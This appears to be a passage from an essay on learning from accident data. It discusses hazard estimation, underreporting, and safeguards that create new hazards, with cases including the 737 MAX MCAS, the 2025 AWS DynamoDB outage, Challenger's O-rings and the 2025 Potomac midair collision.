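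The estimate depends heavily on how people sort the reports. If the hospital records every wrong dose as a "medication error", few types will appear only once and the estimate will be low. If it also records the drug, the ward and the time of day, almost every report will be unique and the estimate will approach 100 percent. The useful level of detail groups together reports that would require the same change in what staff do.

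A combination of conditions is much more likely to be new than a single condition. The system in the earlier section has twenty conditions, each arising once every two years and lasting about 18 days. After ten years, each has arisen about five times, so the maintenance staff know all of them well. There have also been about 48 overlaps between pairs of conditions, spread over 190 possible pairs, and about 37 of those overlaps involved a pair that has overlapped only once. The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next overlap will be a new pair is therefore 37 ÷ 48, or about 77 percent. Most new pairs will be harmless, as most old ones were, but a manager who says that nothing new has gone wrong for years may be overlooking new combinations of familiar conditions.

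A second calculation applies to accidents that have never happened. If each flight has a probability p of an accident, the chance of n flights without one is (1 − p)ⁿ. That chance falls to 5 percent when p is about 3 ÷ n, which gives the rule of three:

with no accidents in n trials, the 95 percent upper limit on the accident probability ≈ 3 ÷ n

The previous section used the same rule to bound the rate of American core melts. If a new type of aircraft has made 100,000 flights without an accident, the rule excludes only rates above about one accident in 33,000 flights. Using the rule to show that the rate is below one in ten million would take 30 million accident-free flights.

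Companies with new technology therefore have trouble proving that it is safe. The National Academies committee describes a company that asked in May 2021 to fly largely automated cargo aircraft commercially, with a controller on the ground and a safety pilot on board. The company argued that it could not afford to gather enough data on flights that earned no money, and that such flights might not resemble real operations anyway. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) refused in June 2022. Both positions are reasonable, since the company needed commercial experience to show that the aircraft was safe, and the FAA wanted evidence of safety before allowing commercial flights.

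Both formulas assume that the system stays the same. Suppose the last 10,000 of those 100,000 flights took place after a major software change. If the change could affect safety, only those flights are relevant, and the upper limit rises tenfold to three in 10,000. On the day of the next major change, the count starts again at zero and the rule gives no useful limit.

The hospital's 12 percent is limited in the same way, because it covers only types of event that could already have occurred when staff filed the 200 reports. Suppose the hospital then installs new equipment, perhaps a safeguard that adds hazards, and a fifth of later reports concern faults found only in that equipment. At first, all of those faults will be of new types, so the chance that the next report is of a new type rises to 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.12, or about 30 percent. Nobody could have calculated this from the old reports.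 Both numbers are best read as minimum estimates of the hazards not yet seen in a stable system, and only if people report events evenly.

### Events that people do not report

People report some kinds of events more readily than others, even in organisations that encourage reporting. In *Checking for Biases in Incident Reporting*, van der Schaaf and Kanse (2004) studied a Dutch chemical plant with a very good reporting culture. Its 200 employees and its contractors filed about two near-miss reports a day, with a guarantee that nobody would be punished. Yet in the 50 reports the researchers reread, operators hardly ever described their own mistakes.

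Researchers asked the operators on one shift at a plant to keep confidential diaries for 15 working days. Twenty-one operators recorded 33 mistakes they had made and corrected, and said they would have reported only three of them to the plant's reporting system. On average, they judged that the others could have had consequences as serious as those in the usual reports. The plant's managers had expected fear or shame to be a major reason for not reporting, but no operator mentioned either. The operators said that there was nothing to learn, that the system was not meant for such events, or that they had fixed the problem and no consequences remained.

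The evidence comes from one shift at one plant, and the operators may have left mistakes out of the diaries as well. Still, the finding matters because a guarantee against punishment wouldn't solve the problem. It also shows that the records lack cases in which an alert person was the safeguard. If the plant later cuts its staff or automates the work, mistakes that operators used to catch may start to cause accidents, and managers will have no record of how common those mistakes were.

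Incentives distort records in other ways. An American pilot who unintentionally breaks a rule can gain limited protection from penalties by reporting the violation to the Aviation Safety Reporting System. Tamuz notes that some pilots file terse reports seemingly just to gain this protection, though others report dangers without any such benefit. The incentive probably causes rule violations to be overrepresented in the database compared with equally dangerous events that broke no rule.

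The system also removes the names of airlines, which encourages reporting but makes combinations harder to find. An analyst can see that two faults are common across the country, but not that they keep occurring together at one airline. Analysts who run an airline's own reporting scheme know the local conditions, but may treat a rare event as a one-off because they cannot see that it has happened elsewhere.

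Selective reporting can make the Good–Turing estimate too high or too low. The Dutch operators often left out problems that everyone already knew about, which makes familiar types look rare and raises the estimate. If staff leave out odd events because the form has no suitable category, the estimate falls.

### Sequences that the risk model leaves out

American nuclear reactors are one of the few places where analysts can measure how much risk models omit, because they compare real events with each plant's model. Reyes (2005), in *Status of the Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program*, reported that about 26 percent of the precursors from 1993 to 2004 involved initiating events or failure modes that the plant's own risk assessment did not explicitly include, even though these assessments were among the most detailed in any industry.

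The figure does not mean that the models understated the total risk by 26 percent, because a model can allow for an unlisted failure indirectly, for example through a pump's overall failure rate. Reyes added that the plants did not necessarily need to model these cases explicitly. Most precursors matched combinations already in the models. The figure is also two decades old, and the models have improved since. But it is a measured rate for something that people usually only guess at, and it is too high to treat a risk model as a complete list.

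Some hazards are missing from risk figures for decades. The Point Beach plant in Wisconsin had a design flaw, discovered in 2001, that could have disabled all of its auxiliary feedwater pumps together. At the Cook plant in Michigan, a problem discovered in 1999 meant that a burst high-pressure pipe could have damaged safety equipment in several places. Both problems had existed since the plants were built. Reyes's staff recalculated past risk by assigning each fault to every year in which it had existed. The four reactors at these two plants then accounted for 47 percent of all the precursor risk from 1993 to 2004. The figures for 1993 included none of that risk when they were first published. Reyes therefore warned against using the recalculated index to study trends, since later discoveries may raise the calculated risk for years that now look safe.

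In other cases, the model includes the parts, but analysts rarely see them combined. NRC's *Results, Trends, and Insights of the Accident Sequence Precursor Program* lists seven precursors from 2010 to 2012 that scored at least 10⁻⁴, three of which contributed to rarely seen accident sequences. In March 2010 an electrical fault at the Robinson plant caused a fire and a partial loss of outside power. The crew started a second fire by trying to reset a relay before isolating the fault. The NRC judged that neither the fire nor the minor equipment failures should have led to a high-risk event individually, but that the crew's poor performance made the situation much more dangerous. The event scored 4 × 10⁻⁴.

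Poor reporting and incomplete models make each other worse, as happened at the Texas City refinery. Its hazard analysts had dismissed overfilling the tower as not credible. In the five years before the explosion, the liquid had risen above the range of the level gauge in more than three-quarters of the tower's startups, and in nearly half of them it stayed there for over an hour. Operators did not report this, and managers did not look for it in the computer records. There had also been eight serious releases from the same vent system, three of which were not in any BP database. If the analysts had heard about any of these events, they could have learned that their list of credible hazards was wrong.

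### What the good record of aviation and nuclear power covers

The strongest objection to this argument is that learning from past data has worked extremely well. Airliners crash far less often per flight than they did in the 1970s. No American reactor has melted down since Three Mile Island, and precursor counts are low and show no upward trend. Nuclear Engineering International's *NRC issues 2025 reactor report* puts 90 of the country's 95 reactors in the regulator's highest performance category for 2025. If new hazards constantly got past safeguards designed from old data, these industries should have many more accidents.

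This objection succeeds against the claim that new hazards often cause disasters in these two industries. An accident rate counts every accident, whatever its cause, so if the rate is low, new hazards can't have been killing people often. But a low rate does not mean that learning from the past has made new hazards rarer. Suppose an industry has 100 accidents a decade, 90 of familiar kinds and 10 of new kinds. Over time it prevents 95 percent of the familiar ones and none of the new ones. The total falls by about 85 percent, to between 14 and 15 a decade, but new kinds of accident now make up more than two-thirds of it.

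If past data mainly protect against familiar hazards, the share of accidents that are of a new kind should rise as the total falls. If the share stays level, the safeguards are probably stopping new hazards about as well as old ones. The manufacturer's 70 percent figure is not enough to determine which is happening, because an accident can result from an outdated assumption and still be of a familiar kind.

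Carroll's account of the nuclear industry fits the less optimistic reading. After Three Mile Island, companies spent heavily on equipment, training and exchanging reports, and he considers the knowledge sharing successful overall. But each time the industry believed it could anticipate its problems, unexpected ones appeared, including the risks of a shut-down reactor and the cracking of metal under stress and corrosion. None of these has caused a core melt in the United States. This may be because people found them in time, because safeguards meant for other purposes would have prevented a melt, or because there have been too few reactor-years for one to happen.

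The record is therefore good evidence about hazards that recur often enough to be reported, in systems similar to those the reports cover. It is much weaker evidence about rare combinations, and almost no evidence about aircraft or reactors of a fundamentally different design. Engineers in both industries also analyse designs for failures that have never occurred, so the record does not purely reflect learning from data.

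Aviation has also stayed fairly similar to the system its past data came from, partly because its rules change slowly. In 2001, the FAA first certified vision systems that help pilots see a runway in poor visibility, but it did not let pilots use them to land without special approval until a rule of December 2016. A delay like that gives people time to collect reports and notice side effects before a change spreads, but it can also keep improvements out of service. Some applicants told the National Academies committee that they avoid features with no established way of showing compliance, even when they might make the aircraft safer.

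## When a safety measure creates a new hazard

A safeguard changes the system it protects, and that change can itself cause accidents. Most simply, the safeguard adds parts and connections that can fail. Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy* gives the example of the Fermi nuclear reactor in Michigan, where a safety device broke off and blocked the flow of coolant to the core.

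A safeguard can also hide faults or change how people behave. A system with a backup keeps running when a part fails, so people may not notice the failure. *When Failure is an Option* (Downer, 2009) describes a rudder control on the Boeing 737 with two slides, one of which did most of the work. In 1995 the FAA warned that the spare could fail without anyone noticing, leaving the aircraft one failure away from disaster for long periods. People may also take more risks because they feel protected.

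Finally, a safeguard may depend on assumptions that later become false. The transformer near Granada disconnected in 2025, probably because it was still set for the voltage of a few minutes earlier. Artificially cooling the planet would similarly depend on nobody interrupting it.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing gave the 737 MAX larger engines than earlier 737s. Its engineers found that, at some speeds, the new engines and their housings pushed the nose up when the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air, was already high. If this angle becomes too large, the wing loses lift. Boeing adjusted the aerodynamics and added software called MCAS, which moved the horizontal stabiliser on the tail to bring the nose down. The head of the American Airlines pilots' union told Congress that Boeing also wanted the MAX to feel like older 737s so that airlines would spend less on training.

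On the Boeing 737 MAX, the MCAS software moved part of the tail to push the nose down. A high reading from either of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors was enough to activate it, according to *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), a report by the US accident investigator, the NTSB. Pilots could reverse the movement with switches on the control wheel, but if the reading stayed high, MCAS pushed the nose down again five seconds after they stopped. The software had created a new link between a sensor and the tail, so a fault that would otherwise have set off false warnings could also drive the aircraft towards the ground.

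Boeing relied on the pilots as the backup, assuming that they would quickly recognise an unwanted stabiliser movement, correct it, and follow the procedure they had learned. On that basis it rated the hazard as "major", which is less severe than "hazardous" or "catastrophic". To check the rating, Boeing had pilots respond to the stabiliser movement in a simulator, but it did not simulate the sensor fault behind it, so they had only one problem to deal with. In the accidents, the sensor fault also set off a stall warning that shook the captain's control column, along with airspeed and altitude alerts, and the crews had to deal with all of these at once.

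Boeing had evidence that its assumption was too optimistic. FAA guidance allows four seconds for a pilot to recognise and react to a runaway stabiliser. In 2012 a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds in a simulator and described the result as "catastrophic". *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, found no evidence that Boeing had told its customers or the FAA about this test.

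In 2016 Boeing extended MCAS, flight-control software on the 737 MAX, to lower speeds. Boeing pilots reassessed the hazard in a simulator and left its rating unchanged, but the company did not redo its analysis of single and multiple failures. It also judged repeated unwanted activation to be no worse than a single one. Key FAA certification engineers later told the government's inspector general that they had not known about the revision, according to American Machinist's *US Investigator Raps Boeing and FAA for 737 MAX Certification*.

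In October 2018 a Lion Air crew in Indonesia took off with the left sensor reading about 20 degrees higher than the right. MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down. The captain eventually cut the power to the stabiliser motor, and the crew adjusted the stabiliser by hand for the rest of the flight. The captain reported the airspeed and altitude alerts to an engineer. On the aircraft's next flight, on 29 October, the sensors still disagreed. A different crew countered MCAS more than 20 times before losing control, and all 189 people on board died.

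On 10 March 2019, the left sensor on an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX read 59 degrees higher than the right soon after takeoff. The crew cut the power to the stabiliser motor, but by then they had to keep pulling hard on the controls to hold the nose up. They seem to have switched the power back on near the end of the flight. MCAS activated once more, and the plane crashed, killing all 157 people on board.

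### The regulator's estimate after the first crash

Eight days after the Lion Air crash, the FAA issued an emergency directive reminding pilots how to handle a runaway stabiliser. On 3 December 2018, its staff estimated that even with the directive, there would be more than 15 fatal crashes and 2,900 deaths over the fleet's 30-year life if Boeing did not change MCAS. They assumed that the fleet would eventually reach 4,800 aircraft and that only one pilot in 100 would respond wrongly.

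An FAA review board considered the estimate on 11 December. The FAA had already decided that Boeing must redesign MCAS. It expected the new software by July 2019 and let the aircraft keep flying in the meantime. The Ethiopian crash came 97 days after the estimate, and the FAA grounded the fleet three days later.

The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure calls this gambling with the public's safety. But the decision whether to wait until July should have depended on the risk during the wait, not on the lifetime total. Fifteen crashes among 4,800 aircraft in 30 years is about one crash per 9,600 aircraft-years. If about 400 aircraft flew for the seven months until July, the expected number of crashes was about 0.02. An official who trusted the estimate could have concluded that there was a 98 percent chance of no crash before July.

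The weak point was the assumption about pilots. Two crews were known to have faced the fault by then, and one of them had crashed. If only one crew in 100 fails, the chance of at least one failure in two attempts is 2 percent. If the crash rate rises in proportion to the share of crews who fail, the risk of waiting changes like this:

| Share of crews who fail | Chance of a crash before July 2019 |
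|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 2% |
| 1 in 10 | 22% |
| 1 in 2 | 70% |

Two crews are a tiny sample, and neither had received the directive, so one in two was probably too pessimistic. But one in ten was plausible, and few people would accept the resulting 22 percent chance of losing an airliner.

The FAA's estimate showed that Boeing had to change the software under any of these assumptions, but it was not good enough to justify waiting. When a decision to wait depends heavily on one uncertain number, an agency should recalculate the risk with a pessimistic but plausible value. The score for the 1977 Davis-Besse event also depended on an optimistic assumption about operators.

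Boeing's use of pilots as a backup also illustrates a problem that Downer described ten years earlier. Regulators assess the crew separately from the aircraft, so a manufacturer can make an aircraft look more reliable on paper by giving a difficult job to the pilot. In November 2018 a Boeing official told the American Airlines pilots' union that MCAS did not depend on a single point of failure because the trained pilot was part of the system, although Boeing had not told the union's pilots that MCAS existed.

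The eventual repair included more redundancy. According to the FAA's *Boeing 737 MAX Timeline* (2022), Boeing submitted new software that used two flight control computers at the same time.

### The Amazon outage of October 2025

MCAS had too little redundancy, but redundant parts can also interfere with each other. Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents computing and storage to other companies. Many of its services depend on one of its databases, DynamoDB. Programs find DynamoDB through the domain name system (DNS), which translates names into the numerical addresses of machines.

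AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) describes how the company keeps these addresses up to date. A program called the Planner regularly writes a new plan listing which machines should receive traffic. Three copies of another program, the Enactor, apply the plans. They run independently in separate locations so that updates can continue if one fails.

Late on 19 October, two Enactors in Northern Virginia came into conflict:

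1. The first Enactor checked that its plan was newer than the one in use and began applying it, but ran into unusually long delays.
2. The Planner produced many newer plans, and the second Enactor quickly applied one of them.
3. The second Enactor then started a clean-up to delete plans much older than its own.
4. At the same moment, the first Enactor finally applied its old plan to DynamoDB's main address, overwriting the newer one. It had made its check too long ago to catch the problem.
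5. The clean-up deleted the old plan. Because that plan was now in use, the address record became empty.

Programs could no longer find the database, although the machines behind it had not failed. The deletion also prevented all three Enactors from applying any new plan. Engineers had to restore the addresses by hand, which took until 2:25 a.m., more than two and a half hours after the failure.

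Services that depended on DynamoDB prolonged the outage by another twelve hours. AWS's system for managing its physical servers holds a temporary "lease" on each one and needs the database to renew it. During the failure, leases gradually expired. When the database returned, the system began renewing so many at once that new leases expired before it could finish. AWS had no established procedure for this, and engineers eventually fixed it by limiting requests and restarting machines.

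New servers could then start, but a backlog delayed their network settings. Automatic health checks tested some servers before the settings arrived, misclassified working equipment as faulty, and took it out of service. As equipment went in and out of service, the extra load slowed the checks, which led to the removal of more capacity. Engineers stopped this by switching off the automatic removal. The AWS outage also disabled the messaging service Signal for hours, according to Heise's *AWS Outage* (2025).

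Several of the parts involved were there to make the service reliable:

| Part | Intended benefit | Role in the outage |
|---|---|---|
| Three independent Enactors | Updates continue if one fails | Two of them conflicted |
| Check on a plan's age | Keeps out old plans | Was out of date when the old plan went in |
| Server leases | Keep track of each server's state | Expired, then overwhelmed the system renewing them |
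| Health checks with automatic removal | Keep traffic away from broken equipment | Removed working equipment |

AWS's customer support site had a different weakness. It switched to another region as planned, and its designers had set it to bypass an account-checking system if that system didn't respond. But the system gave invalid answers instead, and the site locked out legitimate users. Downer describes a similar mistake on a Boeing 777 that suddenly pitched upwards near Perth, Australia, in 2005. Its designers had assumed a broken motion sensor would produce no voltage, but it produced a high one. In both cases the designers had prepared for a part to stop working, but not for it to give wrong information.

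With a single Enactor, AWS would avoid conflicts between Enactors, but updates would stop whenever that one failed. AWS's account covers one failure that redundancy helped cause, and there is no count of the failures it prevented, so the outage does not show that AWS would be better off with a single Enactor. The company switched off the automation worldwide and said it would fix the timing conflict and add protection against incorrect plans before turning it back on.

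### When more redundancy makes things worse

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, many experts wanted more guards at nuclear sites. Scott Sagan, the political scientist who studied close calls with American nuclear weapons, warned in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that extra guards could make the sites less secure. More generally, he argued that adding backups can cause a failure that disables all of them, that people can make less effort because they expect others to do the work, and that organisations can take more risks because they feel safer.

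The case for redundancy is strong when failures are independent. Downer criticizes how engineers calculate its benefits but still calls it indispensable. He also reports experiments in which backups with different designs were safer than identical ones, though less safe than fully independent ones would be.

In the beta-factor model, a third safeguard may add almost nothing, but it can't make things worse. Sagan makes the stronger claim that the added part can itself start the accident. Downer imagines an aircraft that can fly on one engine. Each engine has a 10 percent chance of failing on a flight, and one failure in ten is an explosion that destroys the aircraft. The calculation below also shows what happens if only one failure in 100 is an explosion.

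| Engines | Chance of losing the aircraft if 10% of failures are explosions | Chance if 1% are explosions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 2.8% | 1.2% |
| 3 | 3.0% | 0.40% |
| 4 | 3.9% | 0.41% |

A second engine helps greatly, whether engine failures destroy everything else often or only rarely. The benefit of adding more engines depends on how often such explosions happen. Two engines are best if they are frequent, and three are slightly better than four if they are rare. Boeing used this kind of analysis, with realistic probabilities, when it decided to give the 777 two engines.

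Guards are harder to analyse because they know about each other. In one of Sagan's models, a lone guard has a 75 percent chance of stopping an attack, and every added guard lowers each guard's chance by 15 percentage points. The chance that at least one succeeds rises to 84 percent with two guards, then falls, reaching zero with six. *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job* (Bunn, 2004) changes one assumption, so that each added guard lowers the others' effectiveness by 15 percent of its current value. The combined chance peaks at about 92 percent with five guards, then declines slowly as more are added.

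Bunn considers his version more plausible, since many sites use large guard forces and their managers evidently don't believe that effectiveness collapses at six guards. He also notes that adding guards can make each one more effective. Some guards at American nuclear plants said they would probably run from an attack because they felt hopelessly outgunned, and a larger force might persuade them to stay. He therefore treats Sagan's argument as a warning, and recommends using mock attacks to measure how the number of guards affects security.

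Later theoretical work supports part of Sagan's argument. Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, simulated a security system with increasing numbers of guards and found support for two of Sagan's three mechanisms, including common failures. *Redundancy and Reliability*, a mathematical analysis, also finds that adding people can reduce reliability when they rely on each other's effort. These models show that redundancy can backfire under certain assumptions, but not how often it does.

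### Taking more risk because of a safeguard

Sagan's third mechanism is behavioural compensation. He cites research that found child-resistant caps on aspirin bottles led to more poisonings, because parents left the bottles outside the medicine cabinet. Some researchers go further and suggest that people have a preferred level of risk, so they become less careful whenever something makes them safer.

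The weaker a safeguard is, the less extra carelessness it takes to cancel its benefit. If a cap stops 80 percent of the children who get hold of a bottle, they would have to get hold of bottles five times as often for poisonings to return to their old level. If the cap stops only 20 percent, a 25 percent increase is enough. Compensation is therefore most dangerous when a safeguard is weak and people believe it is strong.

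Sagan argues that a safety measure created a new hazard before the space shuttle Challenger exploded in January 1986. Each critical joint in its booster rockets had two rubber O-rings, and the second was meant to hold if hot gas got past the first. On the night before the launch, engineers at Thiokol, which made the boosters, worried that cold weather would stiffen the rings. The company's four senior managers at first supported a delay. They changed their minds after a NASA official reminded them of the second ring, but the cold stiffened both rings.

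The sociologist Diane Vaughan offers a different but compatible explanation of the same decision. She argues that NASA and Thiokol had gradually come to accept signs of damage as normal, and that their rules required stronger data than the engineers had. Sagan's explanation better fits the managers' change of mind, and one of them later recalled reasoning that the second ring would seal if the first did not. Vaughan's helps explain why the engineers who wanted to wait had the burden of proof.

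Trust in redundancy can also affect training. Until 1982, airlines thought a Boeing 747 was so unlikely to lose all four engines that they taught pilots to treat any sign of it as an instrument fault. That June, volcanic ash stopped all four engines of a British Airways flight over the Indian Ocean. The crew restarted them after gliding out of the ash cloud.

### A test for proposed safeguards

Before adding a safeguard, a designer can ask which new links, shared dependencies and assumptions it would introduce. Suppose the owner of the invented block of flats wants to connect each carbon monoxide alarm to the kitchen fan, so that the fan clears the gas automatically. The table shows the answers for this proposal, MCAS and AWS's Enactors.

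| | MCAS | Three Enactors | Alarm connected to fan |
|---|---|---|---|
| New links | A sensor can move the tail | One Enactor can overwrite or delete another's plan | The alarm can start the fan |
| Shared dependencies | The same sensor drives MCAS and several warnings | All three use the same address record | The fan and boiler draw on the same air |
| Assumptions | Pilots respond correctly within seconds | Updates finish quickly enough for one check | The window vents are open |

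The designer should then ask, for each assumption, whether people would be worse off with the safeguard than without it if the assumption were false. An ordinary alarm with a dead battery gives no protection, but it does not add gas to the room. The connected fan could add gas in a flat with taped vents. A little exhaust would set off the alarm, and the fan would then pull more down the flue and keep the alarm sounding. If 20 of the 100 flats have taped vents, the owner should fix the vents first or leave the fan unconnected.

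The first two columns are easy to fill in after the accidents. Boeing could have filled in much of the first column beforehand, because it knew about the single sensor and its test pilot's slow response. The conflict between the Enactors was harder to foresee, because someone had to imagine a long delay at the wrong moment. The answers can also go out of date, so people need to repeat the test when the system changes, as it did when Boeing modified MCAS in 2016.

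Even if nobody can check every assumption, designers can limit how much a safeguard can do when it goes wrong, without having to predict the cause. After the Lion Air crash, Boeing considered allowing MCAS to activate only once. A load balancer distributes traffic among servers, and AWS is adding a limit on how much capacity one can remove when health checks fail.

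## Whether disasters come from new hazards or ignored warnings

Many disasters come after a warning. Six years before the first 737 MAX crash, for example, a Boeing test pilot reacted too slowly to a runaway stabiliser in a simulator. Some researchers conclude that new hazards are rarely the real problem, because somebody usually knew about the danger and the organisation failed to act. In *On the Edge*, Marcus and Nichols (1999) cite a series of studies suggesting that people could have avoided many accidents by heeding warnings, and add that victims' lawyers invariably find a "smoking gun". If this is right, companies would save more lives by acting on the reports they already have than by searching for unforeseen combinations of hazards.

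### Hopkins's case against Perrow

Andrew Hopkins, an Australian critic of Perrow, has pressed this view the hardest. He makes five objections in *The limits of normal accident theory*. Perrow's theory covers only a very small category of accidents, and its concepts are too vague to establish which ones. Parts of it appear to be wrong. Later attempts to broaden it with ideas about interest groups and power replace the theory instead of extending it. The theory also offers policymakers very little.

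The first objection does little to weaken Perrow's theory, because he never thought system accidents were common. *Was Three Mile Island a ‘Normal Accident’?* (Hopkins, 2001) raises a more serious one, that Perrow's main example was not a system accident. It argues that management failures explain the accident, above all the failure to pass on what people had learned from earlier events at similar plants.

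Hopkins is right that a well-circulated memo about Davis-Besse could have prevented the accident at Three Mile Island, but the crew on duty had not seen one. The same accident can be a system accident for the people in the control room and a management failure for the company that employed the memo's author. In *Issues in safety science*, Hopkins also finds problems with the theory of high-reliability organisations, which Perrow's usual opponents support.

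### Turner's incubation period

The British sociologist Barry Turner proposed an account of ignored warnings before Perrow published his theory. For *Man-Made Disasters* (1978), he studied 84 official British accident reports. He found that disasters typically followed an "incubation period", often lasting years, in which events at odds with people's beliefs about the danger accumulated without anyone noticing or understanding them. Then something happened that nobody could overlook, and people had to revise their beliefs.

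One of Turner's main cases was Aberfan, the Welsh village where a heap of colliery waste slid onto a school in 1966 and killed 144 people, most of them children. Waste had slid before, and residents had complained. Turner identified several reasons why such warnings fail. Experts dismiss complaints from outsiders. Information is scattered among organisations, so nobody has all of it. People hesitate to raise the alarm because they don't want to believe the worst. They may also deal with a "decoy", a visible problem that draws attention away from the more serious one. At Aberfan, residents worried particularly about fine, wet waste. Promises about that waste partly reassured them while the heap kept growing.

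Another of Turner's cases fits the emergent-hazard account just as well. In 1968 a train hit a road transporter that was slowly carrying a 120-ton transformer over a railway crossing at Hixon in Staffordshire, and 11 people died. The crossing's new automatic barriers gave road users 24 seconds' warning of a train, but the transporter needed about a minute to cross. Slow loads had crossed railways safely for years, and the barriers worked well for cars, but the combination was deadly. The haulage company had already raised the problem with the railway after another of its vehicles had trouble at an automatic crossing. So Hixon involved both a new interaction and an ignored warning about it. An incubation period can be both the time when an emergent hazard forms and the time when someone could still notice it.

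### How NASA came to accept O-ring damage

Diane Vaughan's study of the Challenger disaster, *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), explains how competent people can see a warning and accept it, a process she calls the normalization of deviance. The shuttle's booster joints were designed so that hot gas would never damage their O-rings. When engineers first found damage, after the second flight in 1981, they investigated. Tests indicated that a ring could lose considerably more material and still seal, so they classed the damage as an acceptable risk and the shuttle flew again. They handled later signs of damage the same way. Each decision relied on the previous one, and the amount of damage that people considered normal kept growing.

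Vaughan argues that this could happen without anyone breaking a rule or hiding anything. The signals were mixed, because undamaged flights followed damaged ones. Some were weak, because their meaning was unclear at the time. By 1985 damage was so frequent that it had become routine. The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the presidential commission, thought the reasoning was wrong from the start. He argued that the rings were not supposed to erode at all, so erosion showed that the engineers didn't understand the joint, and flights that survived it did not prove there was a safety margin.

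The flight record before Challenger's last launch contained a clearer warning than most people noticed. NASA had examined the boosters from 23 earlier flights, and seven of those flights had O-ring damage in the type of joint that later failed.

| Joint temperature at launch | Flights | Flights with damage |
|---|---|---|
| Below 66°F | 4 | 4 |
| 66°F or above | 19 | 3 |

If temperature had made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven damaged ones would have been about 1 in 250. But the discussion on the night before the launch concentrated on the damaged flights, which had taken place at 53°F to 75°F and showed no obvious pattern. The missing comparison was with the undamaged flights, nearly all of which were warm. Still, the 1 in 250 figure makes the warning look somewhat clearer than it was, because it comes from testing temperature after learning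 that temperature mattered. An engineer in 1985 could also have compared the damage with launch pressure, ring supplier or humidity, and some of those comparisons might have produced a pattern by chance.

### Why a near miss can reassure people

The flights with damaged O-rings were near misses. Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley, who study decisions about risk, have run experiments on how such events affect people. In one, students and NASA staff judged the manager of an unmanned spacecraft project. Everyone read about the same management decisions, but in different versions the mission succeeded, failed, or survived a serious problem through luck. Participants rated the lucky manager about as highly as the successful one, and well above the one whose mission failed.

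In another experiment, participants controlled a simulated Mars rover and chose between driving through a likely dust storm and stopping to protect its wheels. They all had the same information about the risk of wheel failure, but those who were also told that the rover had come through earlier storms unharmed were more willing to drive on.

Whether they were wrong depends on how well they knew the risk. Suppose each storm has a 40 percent chance of wrecking the wheels. Even if a rover survives three storms, which happens 22 percent of the time, the fourth is as dangerous as the first. Now suppose nobody knows the chance, and 10 percent seems as likely as 40. After three safe storms, the lower figure is more than three times as likely as the higher one, and the estimated risk of the next storm falls from 25 percent to about 17. In that case, it is reasonable to take some comfort from a near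 miss. It is a mistake if people already know the risk, as they did in the experiment, or if the next exposure is unlike the earlier ones, as with Challenger's last launch, which was much colder than any before it.

In later experiments on hurricanes, Dillon, Tinsley and a colleague found that people's precautions also depend on how a near miss is described. People took fewer precautions when they heard only that a house had escaped earlier storms, and more when the description also showed how close the harm had come, for instance by mentioning damage next door. An organisation that records a near miss only as "no damage" may therefore lead its staff to ignore the next one.

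### The Washington collision

On the evening of 29 January 2025, an Army Black Hawk helicopter and an American Airlines regional jet collided at an altitude of about 278 feet over the Potomac River, half a mile from Reagan National Airport near Washington, killing all 67 people on board. The jet was about to land on runway 33. The helicopter was following Route 4, which the FAA had drawn along the east bank of the river, beneath the approach to that runway. The NTSB (2025) pointed out in an urgent recommendation that a helicopter at the route's maximum altitude of 200 feet could be as little as 75 feet below a landing aircraft, and even closer if either strayed.

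The danger had been recorded before the collision. NTSB's *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026) covers 944,179 commercial flights into or out of the airport between October 2021 and December 2024. An airliner and a helicopter came within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically 15,214 times. In 85 of those encounters, they were less than 1,500 feet apart horizontally and less than 200 feet apart vertically. Many of the encounters were probably legal, because the counts do not exclude cases where one pilot could see the other aircraft and had agreed to avoid it.

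| Who held information | What they had | What they did with it |
|---|---|---|
| FAA air traffic managers | Radar data, pilot and controller reports | Did not routinely total the close encounters |
| ASIAS, a data pool shared by government and industry | Access to radar data, alerts recorded on board airliners | Saw some risk elsewhere along the river |
| PSA, the airline operating the jet | Its own pilots' reports, data from the pool | Found no raised risk of hitting a helicopter |
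| The Army | 24 near-miss reports in over five years, none from near the airport | Did not ask the FAA for data |
| Controllers in the airport tower | Daily experience of the traffic | Proposed moving the route |

The standard indicator of collision risk near Reagan National could not register the danger at the altitude where the aircraft collided. The indicator is how often a system on airliners orders pilots to climb or descend to avoid a collision. Near the airport it gave 13.9 such orders per 10,000 flights, compared with a national average of 21.7. But the system suppresses these orders when a descending aircraft is below 900 feet, because too many would be false near the ground. Milder warnings continue at lower altitudes, but about half the airliners using the airport did not store them.

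Controllers' reports of close calls between helicopters and airliners were easy to miss among their other reports. Of the 172,518 mandatory reports they filed about the airport's airspace from 2013 to 2024, 90 described such close calls, or about one in 1,900. An automated FAA system did better, flagging 874 risky encounters around the airport between June 2022 and May 2025, but FAA staff reviewed them largely for compliance with the rules and classed none as a near collision.

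Controllers had understood the problem before the DCA midair collision. After a military helicopter nearly hit a regional jet in the same area in 2013, a group of them proposed moving or closing that section of Route 4, and they repeated the proposal in later years. It was rejected, and they could recall no explanation from senior managers, according to *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision* (Homendy, 2026). They also asked the FAA to mark the danger areas as "hotspots" on helicopter charts, but it refused because it used that term only for places on the ground. The FAA could not produce any record of the annual route reviews that its own rules required.

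Jennifer Homendy, who chairs the NTSB, applies Vaughan's idea to the tower's daily work. Controllers had to keep airliners and helicopters at least 1.5 miles apart horizontally or 500 feet vertically, unless a pilot reported seeing the other aircraft and agreed to stay clear of it. Relying on pilots this way kept traffic moving at a crowded airport, so it became routine. An Army instructor told investigators that he sometimes reported seeing distant traffic before he had found it. In November 2024, auditors heard a controller assure airliners that helicopters could see them before the helicopter crews had said so. Since nothing bad happened, nobody had a strong reason to stop these practices.

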